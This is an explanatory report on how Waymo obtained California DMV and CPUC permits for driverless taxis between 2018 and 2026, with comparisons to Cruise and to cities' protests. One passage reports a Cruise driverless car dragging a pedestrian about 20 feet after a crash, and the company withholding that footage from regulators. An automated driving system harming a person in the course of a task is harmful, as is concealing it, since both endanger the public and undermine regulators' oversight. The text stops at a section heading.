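# Waymo's testing and deployment permits in California, 2018 to 2026

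## The permits a driverless taxi needs in California

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, began in 2009 as a Google project. It now runs a ride-hailing service in which passengers call a car from a phone app and ride with nobody in the driver's seat. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to a California regulator, Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas, and more than 10 million trips to date in California alone.

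A driverless taxi needs approval from two California agencies before it can carry paying passengers. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether, where and in what conditions an autonomous vehicle may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses charter carriers such as limousine companies, decides whether the vehicle may carry the public and whether the company may charge for the ride.

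The DMV's powers come from section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code. The Legislature passed it in 2012, allowing tests on public roads and directing the DMV to write rules for testing and public use. Rules for tests with a human driver followed in 2014 and rules for driverless cars in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing. The 2018 rules lasted, with small changes, until the DMV rewrote them in April 2026.

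### The three DMV permits

California's regulators call a car "drivered" when a trained safety driver sits in it and "driverless" when none does. Of the DMV's three permits, the one for drivered testing had the least demanding requirements for the vehicle. Under the regulations in force in 2022, set out in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), an applicant had to prove that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. It also had to test its cars first in controlled conditions resembling the roads where it planned to use them. Many of the other requirements applied to the test driver, who had to have held a licence for three years, with no more than one point on it and no at-fault injury crash in that time, have no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years, and complete the company's training course. The permit covers any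 public road in the state, according to a permit list from the California DMV (2025).

For a driverless testing permit, a company needed the same $5 million and had to certify that its car met level 4 or 5 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering body, which means that the car can drive without a human ready to take over. The company also had to keep a two-way communication link between the car and a trained remote operator, and to monitor that link the whole time the car was driving.

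The company also had to write a law enforcement interaction plan for police, firefighters and ambulance crews, with instructions for reaching the remote operator, getting the car off the road, checking whether it was driving itself and switching off the self-driving mode. The company had to review the plan at least once a year. It also had to notify local authorities in writing of the roads, dates, hours and number of cars involved. The rule required only notice, so it gave cities no power to refuse.

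Neither testing permit allowed the company to charge passengers. For that it needed a deployment permit. When the California DMV (2021) issued Waymo's, it explained that this permit lets a company offer its technology commercially outside a testing programme. The requirements for the $5 million and the police and fire plan still applied. The applicant also had to certify that the car could obey the Vehicle Code and local traffic rules, met federal vehicle standards or had an exemption, had defences against hacking, and recorded its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before any collision. Finally, the applicant had to certify that it had tested the vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe.

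Companies submitted a summary of their test record. It gave the miles driven in autonomous mode, the test methods, and every collision that had caused injury, death or more than $1,000 of damage to one person's property, with the cause and the remedy. The regulations set no minimum mileage. According to the California State Assembly paper, they also did not require a company to progress from one permit to the next. The rules of April 2026 introduced that requirement.

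Before the regulations were rewritten, the DMV had to approve a complete deployment application if the company's testing satisfied it that the cars were "safe to operate on public roads". The regulations did not define that phrase by a crash rate or a comparison with human drivers. They also did not provide for a driving examination, so the DMV judged from what the company submitted. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a staff approval letter from August, gives the current test: the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, or of making an injury worse. This test is more precise about the kinds of harm, but the DMV still decides what risk is "unreasonable". The older rules already let the DMV refuse or suspend a testing permit over an "unreasonable risk to the public".

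### The operational design domain

A permit to drive without a human driver applies only within the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, road types, speeds, weather and hours in which the company has designed the car to drive itself. The company writes the description of the ODD and the DMV approves it. For deployment, the company also had to certify that the car could not drive itself outside the ODD.

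Waymo's entry, in the version that the DMV approved on 21 November 2025, has few limits apart from the map:

- **Road types:** freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads and other roadways, plus parking lots and driveways.
- **Speeds:** all speed limits.
- **Weather:** all rain, fog and other conditions, except that the cars may not run driverless when snow or ice has built up widely on the road.
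- **Hours:** all times of day and night.
- **Map:** one area in Northern California and one in Southern California, which the November 2025 amendment enlarged to take in Sacramento and San Diego, among other places.

An operational design domain (ODD) can be narrow. According to the California DMV's list of March 2025, the robot maker Nuro could deploy in two counties, in fair weather, at 25 to 35 miles per hour. Mercedes-Benz could deploy on certain freeways and highways, during the day, at up to 40 miles per hour.

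A company may operate within narrower limits than its approved operational design domain (ODD). Waymo told the CPUC that it may at any time change the area, hours or road features open to some or all of its cars. The approved map therefore shows where Waymo may drive, which can be a much larger area than the one where customers can get a ride.

Under the California DMV rules, a company with a deployment permit had to file an amended application and get the DMV's approval before it added a geographic area or a type of road, raised the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, moved to a different SAE level, or dropped a restriction such as "no fog". Because Waymo already had few limits on road types, speeds and hours, its later applications to expand have mostly been for new geographic areas.

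### The CPUC's four authorisations

The CPUC's authority is older than the technology. With some exemptions, anyone who carries passengers by motor vehicle for payment in California is a charter-party carrier and needs its permit. In 2018 the CPUC opened two pilot programmes for autonomous vehicles, both without fares. In November 2020 it added two programmes with fares, through the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020), which everyone involved calls the Deployment Decision. The agency's web page, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, matches each programme to a DMV permit:

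| CPUC authorisation | Safety driver | Fares | DMV permit needed first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | Drivered testing |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Deployment |

When the CPUC voted to allow fares, seven companies had driven more than 600,000 miles in the drivered pilot, but none had yet received a permit for the driverless one. Transport agencies in Los Angeles and San Francisco objected that a testing period should be about safety, not revenue. The CPUC allowed fares for both kinds of service anyway. It could do so without driverless experience of its own because it relied on the DMV to judge whether the cars drive safely. It also refused an industry request to let companies apply to both agencies at once, because it uses the DMV permit as evidence that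 a vehicle is safe. Under the decision, a company immediately loses its place in the driverless deployment programme if the DMV suspends or revokes its testing permit.

What the CPUC examines for itself is the treatment of the passenger. An applicant for either driverless programme must submit a Passenger Safety Plan, which has to explain how the company will:

- reduce the risks of riding without a driver;
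- respond to danger inside or outside the car, such as a hostile person;
- teach passengers about the technology and the safety procedures;
- make sure that they can find the right car and get in and out safely;
- let them contact the company during the ride and receive a prompt, full answer;
- collect, answer and keep complaints;
- make all of this work for passengers with disabilities.

A company that wants strangers to share a car must also describe how it will prevent and respond to assault and harassment. Much of the material in these plans covers everyday matters. Waymo's 2026 plan describes a way for riders to sound the horn of the car they are looking for, a prompt on the in-car screen for urgent help, and a tool that lets support staff send a replacement car when a trip breaks down.

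### Advice letters and protests

A company applies to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for driverless deployment by "advice letter", under a procedure modelled on the CPUC's General Order 96-B. The first application is a Tier 3 letter. Staff review it and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it. Companies and their trade associations complained in 2020 that this would take more than ten months and become political, and asked that staff decide alone. The CPUC kept the vote, reasoning that a move from pilot to paid service called for public notice and comment.

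Once a company has that first approval, it needs only a Tier 2 letter for most changes. It files the letter, with a revised Passenger Safety Plan, when a change in operations would "materially affect the approaches" in the plan. Staff decide Tier 2 letters because, in principle, they are only checking that the request falls within what the commissioners have already authorised. Opponents can ask the commissioners to review the staff's decision, as several did without success in 2024.

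Anyone may protest an advice letter within 20 days, but General Order 96-B admits only six grounds:

1. The company did not properly serve the letter or give notice of it.
2. The request would break a statute or a CPUC order, or lacks authority under the one the company relies on.
3. The letter contains material errors or omissions.
4. The same request is already before the CPUC in a formal proceeding.
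5. The request needs a formal hearing or is otherwise unsuitable for an advice letter.
6. The request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, provided that the protest does not reopen an earlier CPUC order.

A protest may not rest on policy objections if the request follows rules that a statute or CPUC order has already set. This bar and the proviso in the sixth ground rule out most of the objections cities want to raise, because the Deployment Decision settled both of their main complaints in 2020.

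Transport agencies in San Francisco and San Diego had proposed that an expert committee judge whether each applicant's cars drove better than a typical human. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) declined because driving ability was the DMV's responsibility. Los Angeles and San Francisco had asked that companies be allowed to charge fares only where the local government agreed. The CPUC rejected that too, saying it would create a patchwork of conflicting rules and give each municipality a "veto power". San Francisco's two transport agencies applied for a rehearing, and the CPUC's *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing* changed parts of the decision but left the deployment programmes in place.

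In 2026, San Diego's public transport operator, the Metropolitan Transit System, protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also argued that the service would hurt taxis and that cities and counties should have a say. Its taxicab advisory committee protested as well. CPUC staff found that neither protest had proper grounds. They referred the safety concern to the DMV and the rest to a separate rulemaking on autonomous vehicle policy.

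The California DMV rules in force until April 2026 required 30 days' public notice before the DMV approved a driverless deployment application. They gave a manufacturer a hearing if its application failed, but contained no comparable procedure for a city that wanted to contest an approval, including on road-safety grounds.

### Adding one city: San Diego

San Diego also shows the order of approvals for a company that already runs a paid driverless service elsewhere in the state.

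1. **Testing.** The drivered testing permit already covers the city's streets, so tests with a safety driver need no new approval. Before testing without one, the company must file to add the area to its driverless testing permit and notify the local authorities.
2. **DMV amendment.** The company applies to enlarge the ODD in its deployment permit. The DMV approved Waymo's enlargement on 21 November 2025. As far as the DMV was concerned, Waymo could now operate commercially in San Diego, but it could not yet sell rides there.
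3. **Tier 2 advice letter.** Waymo sent the CPUC its revised Passenger Safety Plan on 28 January 2026.
4. **Protests.** By the deadline in February, staff had received the two protests from San Diego and 29 letters of support. Waymo replied a week later.
5. **Staff questions.** On 1 May, staff asked how Waymo keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it looks after riders during major disruptions. They did not tie the second question to the transit operator's protest, though it touches the same subject from the passenger's side. Waymo answered on 15 May, and nobody protested in the short comment period that followed.
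6. **CPUC approval.** Staff approved the plan on 14 August 2026, and Waymo could charge fares in San Diego from that day.

The CPUC stage alone took six and a half months, while each of Waymo's earlier Tier 2 letters took less than two. To serve the airport, Waymo would also need the airport's permission. It never needed the consent of the City of San Diego.

### What cities can and cannot decide

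A California city cannot ban driverless taxis, license them, cap their number or require its consent before they operate. The CPUC also rejected requests to let cities demand data directly from the companies or charge their own fees. A city needs authority from the Legislature to impose a local tax, and San Francisco obtained it for app-based rides such as Uber's and Lyft's only after negotiating for a state law.

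A city that runs an airport can still keep the cars out of it or set terms for letting them in. The cars must also obey local traffic rules. Under AB 1777, a 2024 state law, a police officer who sees one break them can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV, normally within 72 hours. According to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The same law lets emergency officials move a car that is in the way, or send the manufacturer an electronic instruction for its fleet to avoid an area. These powers apply to a particular car or emergency, so a city that wants fewer driverless cars on its streets on an ordinary day has to persuade the DMV, the CPUC or the Legislature.

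## From the first driverless testing permit to paid driverless rides, 2018 to 2023

### The testing permits of 2014 and 2018

Waymo has had a permit to test self-driving cars with a safety driver since 2014, when it was still part of Google. Cruise, a rival controlled by General Motors, has had one since 2015, according to the California DMV. By the autumn of 2018, about 60 companies held such a permit, including Apple and most major carmakers.

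On 30 October 2018 the DMV gave Waymo the state's first driverless testing permit. The test area covered parts of Mountain View, Sunnyvale, Palo Alto, Los Altos and Los Altos Hills in Santa Clara County, which Waymo knew well because it and Alphabet have their headquarters there. Its cars could drive by day and night, in fog and light rain, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour. *Waymo Gets California's OK For Human-Free Driving Tests As Robo-Car Skepticism Rises* (Ohnsman, 2018) reported that the permit's wording included freeways, but Waymo planned to begin on city streets in a smaller territory, with its own employees as the first riders.

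Reports of the fleet's size differ slightly. *Waymo Gets Green Light For Robot Cars In California; No Humans Needed* (Said, 2018) gave a limit of 40 cars, while *Waymo gets first California OK for driverless testing without backup driver* (Shepardson and Sage, 2018) reported "about three dozen".

Waymo also said that a car would come to a safe stop and contact Waymo's support staff if it met a situation it could not interpret. Four years later, San Francisco complained mainly that driverless cars stopped in the wrong places.

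### How much driverless testing followed

Companies report their test mileage to the California DMV for each year ending on 30 November. According to The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* (2020), Waymo reported no miles under its driverless permit in the year to November 2019. It drove 1.45 million miles in the state with a safety driver that year, more than any other company. Waymo was still the only company with a driverless permit when the California DMV (2020) published the figures in February 2020.

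Waymo's comments on those figures suggest why. It said its driving in California was mostly engineering development, and most of its large-scale driving took place in Phoenix, Arizona, where it already had thousands of riders. It was also developing a new generation of its driving system in Silicon Valley, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo was arguing against being judged by its disengagements in California (the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode), and did not directly address the unused permit.

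In 2021, Waymo drove 2.3 million test miles in California, again none of them driverless, according to a Verge article copied on techyes.pages.dev. Cruise reported 6,365 driverless miles, and all companies together reported about 25,000.

Waymo began public testing in San Francisco in August 2021 with a safety driver in the car. Judging by the mileage reports, its driverless testing there probably began between December 2021 and November 2022, and it then grew quickly. In the year to November 2023, Waymo drove 1,188,928 driverless test miles in California, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). That was over a third of the total for all companies, which the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) gives as 3.27 million.

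### Two deployment permits on the same day

Both companies applied to the DMV for deployment permits in early 2021 and received them on 30 September. Insurance Journal (2021) describes state documents, obtained by Reuters, that show what each company requested. The table compares the applications with the limits the DMV announced.

| | Waymo | Cruise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date of application | 19 January 2021 | 29 March 2021 |
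| Autonomous miles cited in the application | More than 83,000 in the proposed area | 2 million in San Francisco |
| Safety driver | Yes | No |
| Approved area | Parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties | Parts of San Francisco, surface streets only |
| Approved hours | Day and night | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Maximum speed limit | 65 mph | 30 mph |
| Approved weather | Rain and light fog | Light rain and light fog |

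The DMV gave each company what it had asked for on the safety driver, hours and speeds. It allowed only Cruise to drive without a human because only Cruise had asked to, not because it had chosen Cruise as the company that was ready.

One explanation is that Cruise had concentrated on San Francisco since its beginning and, according to the applications, had driven about 24 times as far there as Waymo had in its proposed area. Waymo also told the DMV that it might switch off autonomous mode on freeway ramps, in construction zones, in heavy rain or on wet roads, which it could do only with somebody in the car to take the wheel. Cruise also had a financial reason to move quickly, because SoftBank's Vision Fund had agreed to pay it another $1.35 billion once it was ready for commercial deployment.

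A Cruise spokesperson, quoted in another Verge article on techyes.pages.dev, said the night-time limit applied to paid driverless rides, but that Cruise could still test at any hour, with or without a driver.

By choosing to use safety drivers, Waymo could operate in a larger area, on faster roads and at any time of day. But it would have to pay a safety driver on every trip, and it could not apply to the CPUC for paid driverless service until it got further approval from the DMV.

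### Cruise charges for driverless rides first

The CPUC admitted Waymo to its drivered pilot in July 2019, and Cruise also took part. In June 2021, Cruise became the first company allowed to carry members of the public in California without a driver, through the CPUC's driverless pilot (Symon, 2022, *CPUC Expands Autonomous Rideshare Services in Bay Area*). Waymo had held a driverless testing permit for two years longer than Cruise, but it did not join the driverless pilot until November 2022.

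On 28 February 2022 the CPUC (2022) gave Waymo and Cruise drivered deployment permits, which let them charge fares with a safety driver present. A company in the drivered pilot could convert its permit without a vote by showing staff that it had a DMV deployment permit. Waymo had asked to do so on 11 November 2021 and answered staff's follow-up questions in January, according to the approval letter from the CPUC (2022). The DMV permits' limits on hours, speed and area still applied, so Cruise could charge only at night even with a driver in the car.

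Cruise had already applied to the CPUC for a driverless deployment permit on 5 November 2021, 36 days after receiving its DMV deployment permit. The CPUC requires applicants to attest that a representative car has operated on California roads for at least 30 days since the company received the DMV permit.

CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) approved Cruise's application on 2 June 2022. The vote was unanimous, according to *GM's Cruise can now charge for robotaxi rides in San Francisco* (Liedtke, 2022). Cruise became the first company in the state allowed to charge the public for rides with nobody in the driver's seat. The service was limited to 30 cars on selected streets outside the dense downtown core, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The cars could not use active rail crossings or lanes with light rail, or operate in heavy rain or fog.

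San Francisco's transport agencies and its Mayor's Office of Disability objected even to this limited service. They complained that Cruise's cars stopped in traffic lanes to pick up and drop off passengers, that the service area left out the city's "Equity Priority Communities", and that Cruise had no wheelchair-accessible cars. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, protested that the service fell short of federal disability law.

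On the service area, the CPUC answered that the Deployment Decision set equity goals but no targets, and did not require companies to serve any particular neighbourhood. It accepted Cruise's Passenger Safety Plan as appropriate for a service with these limits, and required a revised plan before any change to the service's hours, area, road types, speeds or permitted weather. It also acknowledged that there had been too little passenger service to weigh the risks of autonomous vehicles against their benefits.

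### Waymo follows in November 2022

In early November 2022, the DMV amended Waymo's deployment permit to cover driverless cars. Waymo could now charge for driverless deliveries (*Waymo can now charge for fully driverless services in San Francisco*, steamdeveloper.pages.dev), but still not for driverless passenger rides.

On 18 November the CPUC (2022) admitted Waymo to the driverless pilot. The authorisation covered all of San Francisco, part of Daly City and parts of the five cities in the 2018 testing permit, at all hours and on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. Waymo opened driverless rides in San Francisco to the public the same day, for free.

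On 12 December Waymo filed its Tier 3 advice letter for driverless deployment, asking to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco and in part of San Mateo County, around the clock. Four days later Cruise asked to extend its paid driverless service to the whole city at all hours, at up to 35 miles per hour. Cruise's request was only a Tier 2 letter, but staff sent it to the commissioners because it raised policy questions, according to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). The CPUC then considered the two requests together.

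### San Francisco's objections

San Francisco protested both. In *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023), the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and light rail, along with the county transportation authority and the Mayor's Office of Disability, objected that Waymo wanted to operate throughout the city, at all hours, with no limit on the number of cars.

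The city's main evidence was about cars that stopped where they should not. Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, 911 callers reported 92 unplanned stops by autonomous vehicles. Many were on busy downtown streets, at intersections, or on bus and bicycle routes. The city also described Cruise cars that had blocked buses and light rail vehicles, obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, run over a fire hose and entered an emergency scene.

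Most of this evidence concerned Cruise, which accounted for the "large majority" of the 92 stops. San Francisco acknowledged that most of the incidents it had recorded did not involve Waymo. It said it could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or had driven less, because the companies claimed confidentiality for much of their data and the public saw only redacted versions. The CPUC did not require companies to report unplanned stops.

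The city asked the CPUC to:

- define measures of "driverless readiness" and publish the data for at least 30 days before approving any new or larger service;
- keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours;
- let the fleets grow only in fixed steps;
- hold a workshop on data, disability access and changes in the industry.

Los Angeles's transport department wanted Waymo to meet performance standards before it could expand. The California Transit Association, which represents public transport operators, asked for gradual increases in area, hours and fleet size. Waymo had 38 letters of support, many from disability organisations, business groups and charities for older people.

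Waymo replied that it met the requirements of the Deployment Decision and that the objections concerned policy. It argued that the limits on Cruise's first service were irrelevant to its application, and that cities could deal with traffic violations through ordinary enforcement.

### The CPUC's answer

The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) largely agreed with Waymo on the law. Staff found that San Francisco had no proper grounds for protest, but treated its protest as a comment and answered it.

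The CPUC said that the Deployment Decision did not require fleets or service areas to grow in any set sequence. The DMV had approved an operational design domain that included all of San Francisco at all hours, and the CPUC declined to narrow it or limit the fleet.

The CPUC agreed that unplanned stops endangered passengers and other road users. It was especially worried about stops near light rail, since the city has more than 400 crossings that rely on signs rather than active signals. But the Deployment Decision made approval depend on a complete application and a reasonable Passenger Safety Plan. The decision set no standard for past driving, so even a proven record of bad stops would not by itself have given the CPUC grounds under the decision to refuse approval.

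The two sides also disagreed about Waymo's crash record. The CPUC's draft, published in May 2023, said that Waymo's driverless cars in California had not been in any collision that caused an injury. San Francisco replied that federal data showed at least four injury collisions involving Waymo cars in autonomous mode. The CPUC examined the four reports and found that a test driver had been present each time. In three of the collisions, another vehicle had hit the Waymo car from behind, and in the fourth, Waymo reported no contact with its car. No injury was worse than minor. The four collisions did not contradict the CPUC's statement about driverless cars, although those cars still had only a short record.

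San Francisco had calculated that Waymo's cars were in injury collisions more often than average human drivers. It based this on two collisions in six months and an estimated 1.9 million miles. The city scaled the rate up to 100 million miles and compared it with a national average, without adjusting for the type of road. With only two collisions to go on, the CPUC was right to reject the comparison as too uncertain. The data were also too sparse to show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

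The CPUC called San Francisco's incident reports "anecdotes" and told the city to help design better reporting rules in a separate proceeding. The city had asked for that data before the approval, but the CPUC chose to approve first and collect it afterwards. When the city asked for an environmental review, the CPUC similarly said that paid service would generate the information needed to decide whether one was necessary.

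### The vote of 10 August 2023

The commissioners approved both requests 3 to 1 after six and a half hours of public comment (Ionescu, 2023, *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns*). In a CPUC press release (2023), Commissioner John Reynolds said that regulators "do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers, but that he believed the technology could make roads safer.

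The vote had less immediate effect than the dispute might suggest. Both companies could already offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo could also charge for rides with a safety driver, which was the main benefit of the drivered permit it had requested in 2021. But according to Bloomberg's *Google's Waymo, Cruise Get Nod to Expand San Francisco Robotaxis* (2023), it was not charging anyone in the city at the time.

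Fares gave Waymo and Cruise a reason to run more cars. Waymo had 250 in San Francisco, and Cruise had 300 at night and 100 by day, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). Both companies said they would expand gradually, but neither said how many cars it would add.

On 16 August, City Attorney David Chiu asked the CPUC to pause the approvals, Wind Newspaper reported in *Full autonomous ride-hailing services coming to San Francisco*. According to the SFMTA, the city wrote in its challenge to the Waymo resolution that driverless cars had interfered with firefighters and other emergency crews more than 50 times by 7 August, and that the CPUC had still imposed no conditions. The CPUC modified the resolution that November, but Waymo kept its authorisation.

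### How long each company took

| Step | Waymo | Cruise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DMV drivered testing permit | 2014 | 2015 |
| DMV driverless testing permit | 30 October 2018 | October 2020 |
| CPUC drivered pilot | July 2019 | Before February 2022 |
| CPUC driverless pilot | 18 November 2022 | June 2021 |
| DMV deployment permit | 30 September 2021, drivered | 30 September 2021, driverless |
| CPUC drivered deployment | 28 February 2022 | 28 February 2022 |
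| DMV approval for driverless deployment | Early November 2022 | 30 September 2021 |
| Application for CPUC driverless deployment | 12 December 2022 | 5 November 2021 |
| CPUC driverless deployment | 10 August 2023 | 2 June 2022, at night in part of the city; 10 August 2023, whole city at all hours |

Waymo took about four years and nine months to get from its driverless testing permit to permission to charge for driverless rides. Cruise took roughly 20 months and received that permission 14 months before Waymo.

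Very little of that difference arose at the CPUC, which decided Cruise's first application in just under seven months and Waymo's in eight. Most of it arose earlier, since Waymo got the DMV's approval for driverless deployment four years after its driverless testing permit, while Cruise got it within a year. During those four years, Waymo did its large-scale driving in Arizona, did not use its California driverless permit in at least two of the reporting years, and first applied to deploy with a safety driver.

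## Cruise's suspension and Waymo's expansion, 2023 to 2026

### How Cruise lost its permits

Within weeks of the CPUC's vote in August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated two crashes in San Francisco, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). A more serious crash followed on 2 October.

At about 9:30 that evening, an unidentified vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

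Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. According to the DMV's order, the video ended at the first stop and Cruise did not disclose the second movement. The DMV learned of that movement from another agency. A DMV spokesperson later identified the agency as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, according to the news site California Local. The DMV then asked for the full video and received it on 13 October.

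On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit with immediate effect. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems to get the permits back.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions of its regulations, under which the DMV found that Cruise's cars were not safe for public operation, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, that its conduct made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and that public safety required an immediate suspension. The DMV objected to what the car did after it had stopped and to Cruise's failure to disclose it, and based none of its findings on the first impact. The car had been operating under the deployment permit, but the California DMV (2023) explained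 in a separate order that Cruise's driverless test cars might behave the same way.

By 27 October, Cruise had grounded its whole driverless fleet (Hull and Welch, 2023).

The CPUC also pursued Cruise over its disclosures. In December it ordered the company to answer for its dealings with the agency after the crash, and Cruise filed a motion to settle for $75,000. The CPUC then issued a ruling asking why Cruise should not pay $112,500, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had not told the agency the full details. Cruise raised its offer to that sum, the maximum penalty, and the CPUC approved the settlement a few months later, in June 2024, according to Claims Journal (2024).

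General Motors, which owned about 90% of Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work on 10 December 2024. GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. It planned to merge Cruise's technical staff with its own to work on driver assistance and self-driving for private cars, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM did not mention that California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits more than a year earlier.

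### What the DMV asked of Waymo

The DMV's statement and its two orders concern only Cruise. They are based on how Cruise's car behaved and what Cruise left out at one meeting, so their grounds do not obviously extend to Waymo. They do not show whether the DMV privately asked Waymo how its cars would behave with a person underneath.

San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu welcomed the suspension in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) and again urged the CPUC to reverse its "unlimited expansion" of autonomous vehicles. In November the CPUC put Cruise's August authorisation on hold but refused to do the same to Waymo's. San Francisco challenged Waymo's approval in court, but the court rejected its argument that the CPUC had abused its discretion, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*.

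On 11 January 2024, 79 days after suspending Cruise, the DMV let Waymo expand to Los Angeles.

### Three enlargements and their approval times

Waymo has enlarged its paid driverless territory three times since 2023. Each time it needed approval from the DMV and then, through a Tier 2 advice letter, from the California Public Utilities Commission. The dates come from the commission's approval letters.

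| | Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | San José and more of the Peninsula | Rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, more of Southern California, and the Ojai vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMV approval | 11 January 2024 | 17 March 2025 | 21 November 2025 |
| Waymo files with the CPUC | 19 January 2024 | 26 March 2025 | 28 January 2026 |
| CPUC approval | 1 March 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 14 August 2026 |
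| Days Waymo took to file | 8 | 9 | 68 |
| Days the CPUC took | 42 | 54 | 198 |
| Total days between approvals | 50 | 63 | 266 |

The Peninsula is the strip of land south of San Francisco, most of it in San Mateo County. Waymo's 2026 filing gives 1 May 2025 as the date of the second CPUC approval, but the CPUC's letter and its public list of advice letters both give 19 May. If the earlier date were correct, the CPUC's review would have taken 36 days instead of 54.

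### The dispute over the 2024 expansion

Five organizations protested the first expansion: the City of South San Francisco, San Mateo County, the Los Angeles Department of Transportation, San Francisco's county transportation authority and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance. Staff also received 81 letters of support.

In February 2024 the CPUC put the application on hold until 19 June, according to Insurance Journal's *California Puts Waymo Robotaxi Expansion Application on Hold Until June 19* (2024). This kind of hold, which the CPUC calls a "suspension", only gives staff more time and does not affect a company's existing permits. Waymo called it a standard part of the process. Staff approved the application on 1 March, according to the CPUC's *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2024).

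David Canepa, a San Mateo County supervisor, had thought the county would have 120 days to discuss its concerns with Waymo. He told the San Mateo Daily Journal that he was "confused and a bit suspicious" about the quick decision. But the end of the 120 days was only a deadline, and the CPUC notes on its list of advice letters that staff may decide at any time before it.

All the protesters except South San Francisco asked the commissioners to overturn the staff's approval, which remained in force in the meantime. On 20 June 2024 the commissioners upheld it in Resolution TL-19150, by five votes to none according to the CPUC's *Results of Commission Meeting* (2024). Los Angeles and San Mateo County then applied for a rehearing.

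Los Angeles pointed out that General Order 96-B describes advice letters as a quick process for requests unlikely to cause controversy or raise important policy questions, and driverless taxis did both. In its *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024), the CPUC replied that the process is also available wherever an earlier order has authorised it, as the Deployment Decision had. That decision applied throughout California, so the CPUC saw no need for a new proceeding each time a company entered another city.

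The County of San Mateo (2024) argued more narrowly that the decision belonged to the commissioners. Staff may decide a Tier 2 letter only when they are making a technical check, but they had found that Waymo's plan "reasonably" addressed the expansion. The county argued that deciding what is reasonable requires discretion.

This was a good point, because staff can check whether a plan has a section on reducing passengers' risk, but they need judgement to decide whether that section is adequate. The CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024) called the review "straightforward" because the commissioners had already accepted Waymo's original plan for San Francisco. Staff still had to judge whether the revised plan suited Los Angeles and the Peninsula. In 2025 staff again found Waymo's plan both complete and "reasonable for its planned service". In their 2026 approval, they found only that it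 was complete.

San Mateo County cited a federal investigation into Waymo, a recall after two of its cars hit the same towed truck, and a report of six Waymo cars blocking traffic to a freeway on-ramp in San Francisco. The county wanted a hearing to establish the facts, and argued that the CPUC had a legal duty to promote public safety. The taxi drivers complained that Waymo's plan did not deal adequately with police and firefighters.

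The CPUC answered that the DMV was responsible for driving safety and for companies' plans for dealing with emergency crews. It refused a hearing because none of the disputed facts concerned whether the Passenger Safety Plan met the requirements. It also noted that neither NHTSA nor the DMV had withdrawn any of Waymo's authority to operate.

The county said that a larger service area would mean more miles driven, more particulate pollution and more delays to public transport. The CPUC's draft resolution concluded that the expansion was not a "project" requiring review under California's environmental law, and that even if it were, an exemption for passenger services on existing roads would apply. The county argued that the exemption was meant only for public transport.

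Los Angeles and San Mateo County wanted the CPUC to wait for the courts to rule on San Francisco's challenge to the August 2023 approval, since the expansion built on that approval. Los Angeles also wanted it to wait for three bills in the Legislature. The CPUC saw no reason to delay, because no court had suspended Waymo's authorisation and the existing rules still applied.

The CPUC refused both rehearings in October 2024, although it modified the resolution to address some of San Mateo County's points.

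### San José in 2025

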